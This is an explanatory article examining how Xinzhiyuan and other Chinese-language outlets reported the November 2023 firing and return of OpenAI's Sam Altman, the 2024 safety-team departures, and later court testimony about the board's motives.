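# How Xinzhiyuan (AI Era) reported the OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

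## The outlet and the events it covered

Xinzhiyuan (新智元), also called AI Era, is a Chinese-language outlet that reports on artificial intelligence. It covered the November 2023 crisis at OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, whose board of directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, on a Friday and agreed the following Tuesday night to take him back. Xinzhiyuan also covered the safety researchers who left OpenAI afterwards. In February 2026 it used court documents to argue that the crisis had never been about safety. Much of the American press had suggested in 2023 that it was, and the directors had explained very little.

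### Xinzhiyuan

Yang Jing (杨静) founded Xinzhiyuan in 2015 while working as a researcher at the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, a body affiliated with China's Ministry of Civil Affairs, according to *The WeChat AI Field Guide*. ChinaTalk, an English-language newsletter on Chinese technology, compiled the guide no earlier than September 2025. The guide calls Xinzhiyuan one of the earliest and most successful Chinese media ventures to focus on AI, but gives no subscriber count to support this and does not name the outlet's owner.

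Xinzhiyuan publishes on WeChat, the Tencent app that most people in China use for messages and many use for news. Anyone can open an "Official Account" and send articles to subscribers' feeds, much as writers do on Substack. Ministries and companies run these accounts too. WeChat often restricts comments on their articles, so a reader who doubts an article has little besides its text to judge it by.

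Xinzhiyuan publishes repackaged stories from Western technology media, accessible explanations of new research, and some material for enthusiasts. ChinaTalk finds little original reporting in it and recommends other outlets for that, such as LatePost, which is known for scoops and interviews with founders. On a story like OpenAI's, an outlet that works this way takes its facts from American reporters, including any errors. Its own contribution is to choose and arrange the reports and write the headlines.

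The February 2026 article follows the usual structure. It opens with a summary paragraph under the outlet's own name, then retells foreign reports, broken up by screenshots and comments from social media, and ends with a short list of references.

Xinzhiyuan's tone can be excitable. On 21 October 2026 the portal Sina carried its article *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局！最强AI只剩一家，否则熔掉全世界GPU* (2026), roughly "Altman reveals three endgames for SI! Only one top AI is left, or else the whole world's GPUs get melted". (SI is superintelligence; GPUs are the chips that run AI.) After the credit line, the article begins with roughly "What! Did I hear that right?"

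Reposts like this one carry Xinzhiyuan's work well beyond WeChat. The business news site 36Kr, which ChinaTalk likens to TechCrunch, also republishes its articles, some of them in English translation. The English versions should be read with care, because any striking phrase may be the translator's. They also mistranslate names. Xinzhiyuan writes Altman's name as 奥特曼, which is also the Chinese name of Ultraman, the Japanese television superhero, so Altman appears as "Ultraman" in 36Kr's English edition. Xinzhiyuan itself appears as "New Intelligence Yuan".

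36Kr has also cut material when translating. Its Chinese version of an article by the ChinaTalk contributor Zilan Qian omitted whole sections, including a comparison of American and Chinese regulation and an analysis of Beijing's political motives. Qian attributed the cuts partly to political sensitivity and partly to length. Because that article was translated into Chinese rather than from it, and its subject was more sensitive, the example does not show that 36Kr trims Xinzhiyuan's pieces on OpenAI. It is still a reason to prefer the Chinese text over a translation where both exist.

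### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 a six-member nonprofit board still controlled its for-profit subsidiary. Three members were cofounders who worked at the company: Altman, board chairman Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of a policy research center at Georgetown University. Kevin Roose of The New York Times pointed out, in an analysis reposted in apicciano's *The Chaos at OpenAI*, that this arrangement let the board fire Altman without explaining itself.

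Sutskever and the three independents used that power on 17 November. Altman had spent the previous day promoting AI at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation conference in San Francisco. At noon on Friday he joined a video call and found the board on it, as De Vynck, Tiku and Verma reported in *Sam Altman’s ouster at OpenAI exposes growing rift in AI industry* (2023). The directors also removed Brockman as chairman. They expected him to stay on as an employee, but he resigned the same day.

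Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive for two days and promptly pushed to bring Altman and Brockman back. On 19 November, after talks about Altman's return failed, the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a cofounder of the streaming site Twitch, whose term ended on 21 November, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. In a memo to staff, the four directors stood by the firing and said that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined their work.

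Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, then offered Altman and Brockman jobs. On Monday 20 November, Meyer (2023) reported in *OpenAI implosion provides high drama* that both men already worked there. According to Fortune (2023), some of OpenAI's other investors, all venture capitalists, had been ready to fund a new company under Altman. They could not do so while he was at Microsoft, and their stakes in what remained of OpenAI might become worthless.

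The staff had more leverage than the investors. In an open letter they told the directors to resign, appoint two new lead independent directors and reinstate Altman and Brockman. Otherwise, they wrote, they might leave for the new Microsoft subsidiary, where Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for every OpenAI employee. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduces the letter, in which the staff also accused the board of telling OpenAI's managers that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission." The signatories offered this as proof of incompetence. But the board's legal duty was to a nonprofit mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits humanity, and a director who took that duty literally could have meant the remark seriously.

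The number of signatures rose through Monday. Fortune reported more than 500 out of about 700 employees, and its writer understood that a venture capital firm had helped draft the letter. By the afternoon, *700 of OpenAI's 770 Employees Threaten to Quit* (Quinn, 2023) cited The New York Times for a count of more than 700 out of 770. The revolt was nearly unanimous, though perhaps not quite as spontaneous as it looked.

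Sutskever, the chief scientist, was one of the signatories. The Daily Beast's *OpenAI Co-Founder Is Very Sorry About Sam Altman’s Shock Firing* quotes his post on X from that morning, in which he wrote, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," and promised to do everything possible to reunite the company. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023), in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, pointed out that he was threatening to quit unless the board he sat on resigned.

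After one of the four directors switched sides, the other three gave way. On the night of 21 to 22 November, the parties agreed that Altman would return as chief executive under a new board. Altman named its members a week later in a message to staff, which AI_Fox (2023) posted in English and Chinese on the video site Bilibili as *Sam 重返OpenAI后致公司的讯息(中英双语)*. They were Bret Taylor as chair, the economist Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, the only one of the four to keep a seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Altman said he had "zero ill will" toward Sutskever, whose future at the company, Gizmodo noted, was still undecided.

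### What the board said and what others inferred

The board said publicly on 17 November that, after a review, it had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered it in carrying out its responsibilities, and that it no longer had confidence in him as leader. *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (mjtsai, 2023) quotes the statement. The directors did not mention a dispute over safety or give an example of Altman's lack of candour.

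The next day OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, went further in an internal memo that Axios obtained. He told staff that the decision was not a response to malfeasance or to anything in the company's safety practices, and described a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. The memo is the nearest thing to an official denial that safety was the cause, but Lightcap was not on the board and had not taken part in the decision. "Safety practices" is also a narrow phrase. Directors could find nothing wrong with the company's procedures and still think that it was moving too fast, or that they could not trust its chief executive to tell them if something went wrong.

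Toner stayed close to the official line at the time, saying that the decision concerned the board's ability to supervise the company, according to Gizmodo's *The Old OpenAI Board*. In May 2024 she spoke more bluntly of "outright lying", which made it impossible to trust Altman, according to Lawler's summary in *Former OpenAI board member explains why they fired Sam Altman*. The public did not yet have the 52-page memo in which Sutskever made the case to the independent directors, alleging a "consistent pattern of lying", according to thezvi's *OpenAI*. Nor did it have the email in which Microsoft's Kevin Scott explained the crisis to the company's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

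Reporters' sources gave a different, or at least fuller, account. De Vynck and colleagues described a power struggle over Altman's drive to turn OpenAI into the leading AI business, which some employees saw as a betrayal of its mission. According to Semafor, the technology news site The Information reported that Sutskever felt the company was moving too quickly and not putting safety first.

Columbia Journalism Review gives the most specific account. Altman wanted outside money to speed up research, while Toner feared that moving faster might produce a dangerous system. Toner then wrote an academic paper on AI risk, and Altman reportedly complained that it was too critical of OpenAI and too favorable to Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI staff. Altman allegedly tried to remove Toner from the board, and Toner and Sutskever reportedly cited the attempt as evidence against him.

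These accounts often use "reportedly" and "allegedly" because they rest largely on anonymous sources. If the last one is right, a disagreement about AI risk led to a fight over a board seat, and the conduct of that fight became a reason to distrust the chief executive. Someone who attributes the firing to safety and someone who attributes it to a lack of candor could then both be describing the same chain of events.

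Other writers inferred by elimination that the motive was safety. The Daily Beast's opinion piece *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI's Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* argues roughly that, because an executive had ruled out malfeasance, the talk of candor must be a pretext and the true motive must be the directors' fear of AI. But ruling out malfeasance does not show that the talk of candor was a pretext. A chief executive can mislead a board without committing any financial or legal wrong, and that is more or less what the board had accused Altman of.

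The fear of AI was associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Many of its members give priority to the risks of advanced AI. Fortune (2023) called it a controversial philanthropic movement built on a radical form of utilitarianism, and mentioned its most notorious adherent, Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. A jury had convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud two weeks before the firing, so calling a director an effective altruist that month was hardly neutral.

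Fortune linked two directors, McCauley and Toner, to effective altruism and called Sutskever's position unclear. The evidence was mostly that both held board seats at organizations close to the movement. The Daily Beast reported that an OpenAI spokesman denied any director was an effective altruist. The two accounts may differ because having ties to a movement is not the same as belonging to it. Two of the six directors could not remove anyone by themselves. The firing also needed the votes of Sutskever and D'Angelo, so anyone who attributes it entirely to effective altruism has to explain those votes too.

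### The departures of May 2024

Sutskever remained an employee after the crisis but, according to reports that Semafor collected, did not return to the office. On 14 May 2024 he announced that he was leaving after almost a decade, and within hours Jan Leike published a post that began "I resigned". Fortune (2024) asked whether OpenAI was hollowing out its safety staff, and noted that another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, had already left, reportedly fired for leaking.

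Sutskever and Leike had jointly led OpenAI's Superalignment team. The company set it up in July 2023, four months before the crisis, to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. When OpenAI announced the team, it warned that such AI could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction." After the two leaders resigned, the company disbanded the team and said other research groups would absorb its work, Quartz reported.

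Leike gave his reasons publicly on X on 17 May. He wrote that over the past years "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to ...". He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a ...", and that the company was long overdue in getting serious about the implications of artificial general intelligence. Fortune (2024) reported his remarks the same day.

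Leike, a senior insider, said under his own name what the press had attributed to unnamed sources six months earlier, that people at the top of OpenAI disagreed about safety and products. But he had never sat on the board, and he was explaining why he left, not why the directors had fired Altman.

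## How it reported the firing, the return and the departures

The coverage described below comes from other outlets that wrote for Chinese readers in the same months, not from Xinzhiyuan's own articles of 2023 and 2024, and does not represent Xinzhiyuan's view. Those outlets had the same limited information as the American press, and several of their writers soon looked for a larger reason behind the board's complaint about candour.

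### The first explanations

The board fired Altman at four o'clock on Saturday morning, Beijing time, and the technology site PConline had published a report by 8:15. *突发!ChatGPT创始人Sam Altman被开除公司* ("Breaking! ChatGPT founder Sam Altman fired from the company"; Asgardia, 2023) gave only the board's own reason for the firing, but its summary used harsher wording than the board's statement. It called the board's review an "internal investigation" and turned the lack of candour into dishonesty, although a closer translation of the statement followed a few lines later.

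A column by Ge Jiaming (葛佳明) of the financial news site Wallstreetcn contained a worse error, at least in the version that PANews edited for republication. It said that Altman's lack of candour had hindered *his* ability to carry out his duties, but the board had said that it hindered the board's ability to carry out its own. The error makes a complaint about oversight read more like one about job performance, and readers who miss the point about oversight have more reason to suspect that the board was hiding its real motive.

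Ge reported that some people in the industry blamed the firing on a quarrel over how to divide the profits once OpenAI went commercial, and others on a power struggle involving Microsoft and other shareholders. He thought it likelier that Altman and Brockman had fallen out with Sutskever over AI safety, the speed of development and commercialization. American reporters were hearing something similar from unnamed sources. Ge pointed to OpenAI's 奇葩 ("bizarre") board structure to explain how Sutskever brought three other directors along. That structure explains why four directors had the power to remove a chief executive, but not why the three independent directors wanted to.

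A more concrete version of the dispute appeared on 19 November in an individual's post on the question-and-answer site Zhihu, titled *The Story of Sam Altman and OpenAI* (2023) in its English text. The post describes two factions competing for GPUs. Altman's business faction wanted the chips to run ChatGPT and the new store for customized chatbots, while Sutskever's research faction wanted them for GPT-5, AI agents and safety work. If this was right, Sutskever was hardly asking OpenAI to slow down, since he wanted more computing power for a stronger model as well as for safety. However, the post relies on hearsay ("It is said that...") and wrongly states that the board had "investor representatives".

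By 27 November, Altman was back in charge, and Cai Shumin, Ma Yunfei and Qin Mingwei (2023) took a longer view in *OpenAI动荡背后的理想与现实* ("The ideals and reality behind OpenAI's turmoil"), published in International Finance News. They noted that the board's announcement opened with OpenAI's legal status as a 501(c)(3), a nonprofit under the American tax code. Big profit-seeking companies tend to be the villains in science fiction, they wrote, and OpenAI's nonprofit status had given it a "utopian" air that won it much early support. They saw the firing as one round in a clash between that ideal and commercial reality, which they expected to continue. They also viewed the staff revolt less favourably than much of the press did, writing that Altman returned through Microsoft's mediation and the employees' coercion (威逼).

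Another Chinese account, which the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive carried, put most of the weight on governance. It described Altman and Brockman as victims of a structure they had designed themselves. Donors, Elon Musk among them, had promised the original nonprofit $1 billion, but little more than $100 million arrived, so OpenAI set up the for-profit subsidiary to raise more. Citing media reports, the account set out how the subsidiary was to share its profits:

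- The earliest investors would get their money out first.
- Microsoft would then take 75 percent of profits until it had recovered its $13 billion.
- Once profits reached $92 billion, Microsoft's share would drop to 49 percent, with the remainder going to other investors and employees.
- At $150 billion, the investors' stakes would pass to the nonprofit for nothing.

Investors on these terms had a large claim on future profits but no vote on who ran the company. Microsoft learned of the firing only minutes before the public did. Chinese writers disagreed about what Microsoft owned. Cai and colleagues wrote that it held 49 percent of the shares and wondered whether it would now demand a board seat, while according to the Coinlive account it ultimately owned no equity and was more like a commercial partner.

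In the same account, the affair had a "flavour" of altruism, a much milder description than in the American commentary that blamed effective altruism outright. Ge's explanation did not depend on the movement, because he thought that Sutskever played the leading role and that the board's structure made the affair possible.

### Palace intrigue

Chinese media often called the crisis 宫斗 (*gongdou*), "palace intrigue", a term familiar from television dramas in which consorts and courtiers scheme against each other at an imperial court. 世昕 (2023), writing for the outlet 刺猬公社 ("Hedgehog Commune"), described the events as seventy-two hours of palace intrigue. The article opens on the Thursday evening, with Altman chatting to artists in an Oakland warehouse a few hours after his speech at the Asia-Pacific summit. Sutskever texts him, calling him to a meeting the next day. 世昕 wrote that the 刀斧手, the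 men with swords and axes who wait in hiding in old Chinese tales, were ready behind the message, and called the meeting a "trial".

The dramatic account is a good read, and it casts Altman as the unsuspecting victim, Sutskever as the plotter, and the independent directors mostly as extra votes. It also goes beyond the facts in one place. 世昕 reported the vote as four to two, which requires Brockman to have voted against. But according to the same article, Brockman was absent from the meeting and unaware of it, so the second vote against can only be a guess about what he would have done.

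The financial news service Zhitong, in *Altman's followers' expectations are dashed!* (2023), wrote of a "power struggle", a phrase it took from The Information. Ge and the International Finance News reporters both used 政变, "coup". The word suggests that the directors seized a power that was not theirs, although they had the authority to dismiss the chief executive. Writers could use these terms without explaining the crisis as a fight for power. Cai and colleagues put *gongdou* and "coup" in quotation marks and in the same sentence turned to the conflict of ideas, which they thought would outlast the drama.

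### The Q* letter

A more alarming explanation appeared on 22 November, when Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* described a letter in which staff researchers had warned the directors about a discovery that might threaten humanity. The discovery was connected with a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), which some people at OpenAI thought could be a breakthrough towards artificial general intelligence. Q* could reportedly solve grade-school mathematics problems that had not appeared in its training data, according to The Decoder. This excited researchers because it hinted at reasoning, which language models of the time did poorly.

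The evidence that any of this had influenced the board was weak. Reuters relied on two sources, had not seen the letter and did not present it as the only reason for the firing. One source told Reuters that OpenAI had acknowledged both the project and the letter in a message to staff. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the message, from Murati, had alerted employees to certain media stories without commenting on their accuracy. A source told The Verge that the board never received such a letter. Sutskever, the director who led the move against Altman, was reportedly responsible for developing Q*. If so, he would not have needed a letter to learn about it.

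The rumour fitted a question people were already asking. On 23 November the investor Marc Andreessen, who liked to mock people afraid of AI, asked on X, "Seriously though — what did Ilya see?" Musk replied that something must have scared Sutskever enough to want Altman gone (Fortune, 2023), but neither man had any evidence of what it was.

Chinese-language coverage first presented the story as a question. BlockTempo, a cryptocurrency news site that publishes in traditional characters, asked in a headline whether the warning of an AI that "threatens all humanity" was the real reason Altman had lost power. It was less tentative in its introduction to Altman's letter of return, where it said he had lost his job over a difference of ideas. The Chinese service of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle presented the events as part of a wider contest in *两大AI流派角力* ("Two schools of AI wrestle"). In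 the caption to the picture above the article, it asked whether people would soon be unable to control AI.

A year later, slides from Sichuan University Library (2024) presented the unseen letter about Q* as fact. Their timeline of "*gongdou* season one" begins on 14 November 2023, three days before the firing, with several researchers writing to the board to warn that Q* might threaten humanity. The entry has no source and no "reportedly", though a lecturer may have added the doubts aloud.

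### Denials and departures

Readers had reasons to doubt the safety explanation. Emmett Shear, the second interim chief executive, asked about the firing before he took the job and wrote afterwards, "The board did not remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety". *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*, a WIRED article, quotes him adding that the directors' reasoning was "completely different from that". Shear heard this from the people who hired him, so he was closer to the decision than Lightcap. But he ruled out only a "specific" disagreement on safety, so the directors may still have felt a general unease about where Altman was taking the company.

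In March 2024 the law firm WilmerHale finished its review, and OpenAI published a summary. Four days later, Gerut (2024), *萨姆·奥尔特曼证实重回OpenAI董事会* ("Sam Altman confirmed to rejoin OpenAI's board"), reported the result on Fortune's Chinese site. According to the summary, the review attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers. This explicitly rules out two of the three disagreements that Ge had listed in November. The review found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but also that Altman's conduct had not required his removal and that the directors had given him no chance to respond to their concerns.

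Gerut pointed out that the summary did not explain what had destroyed the trust. The review is therefore strong evidence against the idea that a dangerous product had frightened the directors, but weaker evidence against the idea that disputes about safety had damaged relations.

In May, Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI. An article that Coinlive carried in Chinese, with an English version, went through the thirteen posts in which Leike explained his resignation. OpenAI had promised the Superalignment team 20 percent of its computing power, but according to the article the team got less. The Chinese text describes the promise as partly 画大饼 ("painting a big pie"), an idiom for making promises that won't be kept. Leike was now a named witness to the fight over chips that the Zhihu post had described in November, at least as it affected the safety team.

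The article also reported that departing employees had to sign an agreement not to criticize OpenAI or else give up their equity. One who had refused said the leadership had long disagreed about how much to prioritize safety. The article connected this directly with the crisis, saying that the conflict between a "technical camp" and a "market camp" had been building to a breaking point since the previous year's *gongdou*. It cited Vox as saying that safety-minded employees had gradually lost trust in Altman. It also quoted an internet user who said they woke up every morning wondering what Ilya had seen.

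In this account, the departures strengthened the view that the firing was about safety, two months after a review had rejected that view. The departures are weak evidence for it, because Leike was explaining his own resignation, and some of the shortage he described may have come after the firing.

By now Sutskever was portrayed as a grander figure than the schemer of the first weekend. In an essay that survives in a rough machine translation, Chen Bin called him the soul of OpenAI and one of the founders of the "Assassination of the King", where "founders" presumably means instigators. In the translation, he leads a "security team", because the Chinese word 安全 means both safety and security. Chen thought Sutskever's exit had hastened a split in the company.

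After Murati resigned as chief technology officer in September 2024, the commentator Lan Xi wrote on Weibo that the "palace coup" had never been resolved in the way it seemed. According to the post, employees thought that Altman's attention to products had starved basic research and so let Anthropic and xAI catch up, a grievance that had little to do with danger. Murati had held up a launch because she considered the technology immature, which could be a worry about safety or just about quality.

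The Sichuan slides list the end of the Superalignment team under "*gongdou* season two". Their heading describes the team as 出局, a word for players knocked out of a game. The entry also covers Sutskever's next company, Safe Superintelligence, which by September 2024 had ten employees, $1 billion in new funding and a $5 billion valuation.

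## How it retold the crisis from court documents

On 22 February 2026 Xinzhiyuan retold the crisis using internal documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Musk, who cofounded OpenAI, was suing them for abandoning its nonprofit mission, and the case had made many of the company's internal documents public. Xinzhiyuan told readers they should no longer see the firing as a noble clash over AI safety. It relied mostly on an email that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote two days after the board removed Altman.

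### The case against Sutskever

Xinzhiyuan drew two causes from the email: OpenAI's research and product teams were competing for computing power, and Altman had promoted Jakub Pachocki, a researcher who had worked under Sutskever. Xinzhiyuan turned the promotion into a story of jealousy and announced that Sutskever's image had collapsed.

It also recalled the chants of "Feel the AGI" (artificial general intelligence) that Sutskever used to lead among staff, and the effigy he once burned. These stories make him look like the leader of a small cult, but they do little to support the argument that his motives had nothing to do with safety. The effigy stood for an AI whose aims had diverged from those of its makers, and burning it was a theatrical warning about safety.

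The article ends with readers' comments hostile to Altman, which is odd for a piece that has just blamed Sutskever. It omits the evidence that might explain the hostility. Xinzhiyuan did not mention the 52-page memo in which Sutskever accused Altman of lying, although other outlets had been discussing it since the previous November. It also left out effective altruism, Helen Toner, and Jan Leike's public complaint that OpenAI had neglected safety. These omissions leave one director's grudge as the explanation for the firing, although no director could fire anyone alone.

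Xinzhiyuan also made factual errors. It dated Sutskever's departure to March 2024, but OpenAI (2024) announced it on 14 May. It treated Mira Murati as if she had a vote, though she was an executive, not a director. It also muddled Greg Brockman's exit, since the board had already removed him as chairman when he quit. Scott's email would have corrected the last two errors, because it names the four directors who acted and puts Brockman's removal before his resignation.

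### What Scott wrote

Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026) published the email on 1 February, three weeks before Xinzhiyuan's article, under the heading "Why the OpenAI board really fired Sam Altman". The newsletter wrote that heading, whereas Scott offered only Microsoft's "best understanding of what was going on". He addressed the email to Frank X. Shaw, Microsoft's head of communications, probably to help him deal with the press, and also sent it to Satya Nadella and three other colleagues.

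The full text appears in *Why Sam Altman was fired*, an article on an Indian media-trade site. Scott began with what he called a "perfectly natural tension" between Research, which trains new models, and Applied, which runs products such as ChatGPT. The products had succeeded, so staff and GPUs went to them. Researchers could always use more GPUs and blamed Applied when they had to wait. Scott thought this was short-sighted, because the researchers would have had far fewer GPUs without Applied. He also argued that Altman was doing the only reasonable thing by pressing Microsoft for more.

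The Zhihu post of 19 November had described much the same contest, so for Chinese readers the email mostly added a named source and his job title to an old rumour. The contest could still have involved safety. Scott was writing about researchers who build models, but Leike's Superalignment team was also short of chips. By leaving Leike out, Xinzhiyuan could present computing power and safety as separate subjects.

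Xinzhiyuan's idea of jealousy has a basis in Scott's account, although he never used the word. He called the Pachocki matter "deeply personal" to Sutskever. Scott said that Pachocki was making the research breakthroughs, and that his work sped up after Altman put him in charge of the main model research. Scott thought that Sutskever had "a very, very hard time" watching someone who used to work for him become the leader. He added that it was perhaps worse that Pachocki was solving a problem on which Sutskever had spent years with little or no progress. Most readers would call that jealousy, but Scott introduced it with "I think" and was guessing at the feelings of a man at another company.

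Scott also tried to explain why the other directors went along, but Xinzhiyuan left this out. In an ordinary company, he wrote, an employee who loses an argument with the boss accepts the decision or quits. But Sutskever was also a founder and a director, and he could take his complaint to a board that was "highly susceptible" to it. Scott blamed the board's susceptibility on inexperience and on two directors he described as "effective altruism folks". He thought they would have liked unlimited money to build and study AGI-like systems, but not to do anything with them.

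Scott gave no evidence for this unkind description, but it describes a disagreement about what advanced AI is for and whether to release it. So Xinzhiyuan's main document contains a clash of ideas after all.

Scott was badly placed to know why the board acted. Microsoft had no seat on it, and by his own account he heard of the firing only minutes before Altman did. He was not neutral either. According to GeekWire, a technology news site in Seattle, Microsoft had a new subsidiary ready for Altman by Saturday evening, the night before Scott wrote, and estimated that taking in OpenAI's staff would cost about $25 billion. On Tuesday, Scott was helping to vet candidates for the new board and rejected one with a "Strong strong no".

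The email is more credible because Scott wrote it to colleagues months before Musk sued, so he was not preparing a defence. But as far as the press coverage shows, he did not have to defend it in court. Musk's suit named Microsoft as a defendant, and when Scott testified in May 2026, the questions GeekWire reported were about a different email, from 2018, on OpenAI's plans to make money. His theory about Sutskever and Pachocki is the opinion of a well-informed outsider.

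### Sutskever under oath

Sutskever gave his own account in a deposition on 1 October 2025. On the first page of his memo, he had accused Altman of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against each other. Sutskever said that he wrote the memo because the independent directors had asked for supporting screenshots, and that the request most likely came from Adam D'Angelo. He sent it to them in a form that would disappear after reading. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions] disappear". He said the action he had considered appropriate was "termination".

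Sutskever wrote in the memo that Altman had pitted him and Pachocki against each other. When a lawyer asked what the lie had been, Sutskever said that Altman had told them "conflicting things about the way the company would be run." This partly supports Scott, since Pachocki's rise clearly bothered Sutskever. But the complaint is about what Altman told the two of them, and Sutskever may have resented Pachocki and also been right that Altman misled them both.

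The timing fits poorly with the jealousy story. Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for "at least a year", which takes his doubts back to late 2022 or earlier. Scott did not date Pachocki's promotion, though he wrote that progress had accelerated in the past few weeks. If the promotion was recent, it may have hardened Sutskever's doubts but cannot have started them. Sutskever said he had waited to act until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman, and several directors had left by then.

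Sutskever repeated the main points in person at the trial on 11 May 2026. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that he had collected evidence against Altman for about a year. That sounds more methodical than his account in the deposition, where he said "planning" was the wrong word because removing Altman had not seemed feasible. According to Fortune (2026), he also said he had later signed the letter supporting Altman's return to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

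Sutskever's remark that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to safe AGI", reported in Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*, bears directly on Xinzhiyuan's claim. Arise TV's *Ex-OpenAI Scientist Says He Spent Year Gathering Evidence Against Altman* has a broader version, in which such conduct was not conducive to any grand goal. In that wording, safety is one of several things that dishonest management would harm. The remark is hard to reconcile with the view that safety played no part, though it falls well short of a dispute about whether a particular model was dangerous.

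Sutskever did not present his own exit as a protest either. In May 2024, Fortune reported that his parting statement praised OpenAI's leaders and Pachocki, his successor as chief scientist, and predicted that the company would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". In the deposition, he said he had left because he had "a big new vision" better suited to a new company. People are usually polite when they leave, so the praise for Pachocki is a weak answer to Scott. But the two statements make Sutskever a poor example of someone who quit over safety, and Xinzhiyuan's scepticism on that narrower point was reasonable.

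Sutskever still owned part of OpenAI, the value of his stake had risen since he left, and he thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. Testimony that damaged Altman went against those financial interests, which gives it a little more weight, but he had also founded a competitor by then, which partly offsets this.

### Murati's screenshots

OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, spent much of her time in the deposition asking where the memo's contents came from. Sutskever said that most or all of the screenshots had come from Mira Murati. The memo stated that the startup incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who, according to the memo, had heard it from Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer. Sutskever had not asked Lightcap about it or spoken to several other people whom the memo named as witnesses. "It didn't occur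 to me," he said, adding that he had "fully believed" what Murati told him.

The best objection to the memo is that Sutskever, its author, had checked little of it, even though it drew heavily on one colleague's material and the board was about to dismiss a chief executive on the strength of it. Sutskever more or less conceded this. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this", though he denied having since learned facts that changed his view. He also called the process that led to the removal "rushed" and, like Scott, blamed the board's inexperience.

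Murati's own testimony, played in court as a recording on 6 May 2026, later repaired some of the damage by turning second-hand claims into first-hand ones, made under threat of perjury. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) quotes her describing Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person." Her testimony is not independent support for the memo, because she was its main source.

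Her most serious example concerned safety. In *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*, Harrison Dupré (2026) relays a report that Altman wrongly told Murati that the legal team had cleared a new model to skip review by OpenAI's internal safety board. When a lawyer asked Murati whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no". A section of Sutskever's memo seems to cover the same episode, involving GPT-4 Turbo and Jason Kwon, the company lawyer whom Altman had allegedly misquoted. Sutskever admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

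If Murati is right, the episode was about both candour and safety, because a chief executive misreported legal advice on whether a model needed a safety check. Xinzhiyuan published its article too early to use Murati's recording, which the court played more than two months later, but it could have used the memo, which Sutskever had already discussed in his deposition.

Murati is a complicated witness because she supplied the material against Altman and then led the effort to bring him back. In June 2026 she told a Bloomberg conference that the board's decision could have been catastrophic for the company and that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026) ("Former OpenAI CTO recalls Altman's removal"), from the technology desk of the Chinese portal Phoenix, reported her remarks alongside Toner's less flattering testimony that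 Murati was watching to see which way the wind blew, without realizing that she was the one who decided it.

### Toner's reasons

Jealousy of Pachocki cannot explain why Toner, Tasha McCauley and D'Angelo voted as they did. In video testimony that the court heard in May 2026, Toner said there had been "no one single cause". She said the directors had discussed "a pattern of behavior" related to Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight." She also said that one starting point for the decision came when Sutskever confided his concerns to her (Click2Houston, 2026).

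Toner and McCauley had complaints that did not depend on him. Both testified that the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and that they found out from screenshots on Twitter. McCauley called it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen that way. Toner was used to the board knowing little and was not surprised, but she thought it showed that OpenAI lacked adequate processes for decisions that affected its mission. Altman answered that ChatGPT was a "research preview" built on existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months. He acknowledged that he probably had not emailed the directors about that particular release.

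Altman's defence is partly fair, since nobody at OpenAI seems to have expected a research preview to reach 100 million users in two months. But a board that learns about a product from social media can do little about the product's safety.

Toner and Sutskever were two of the four directors who fired Altman, but his testimony showed that they disagreed on basic questions. He testified that her academic paper of October 2023, which he remembered as praising Anthropic, had struck him as "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, and that at one point he had supported removing her from the board. He also confirmed that Toner told the executives after the firing that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which that would be true, but at that moment his answer was "definitely 'No'".

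### A different culprit

TMTPost, a Chinese business and technology outlet, had dismissed the safety explanation more than three months before Xinzhiyuan did, and on better evidence. *Ilya’s 10-Hour Deposition in Musk v. OpenAI Lawsuit Reveals Explosive New Details* (Sun, 2025), published in its English edition, drew on the deposition and the memo. Sun wrote, "The crisis wasn't ideology. It was governance failure." In this account, the directors acted because they could no longer trust what the chief executive told them, which is close to what they said publicly in 2023.

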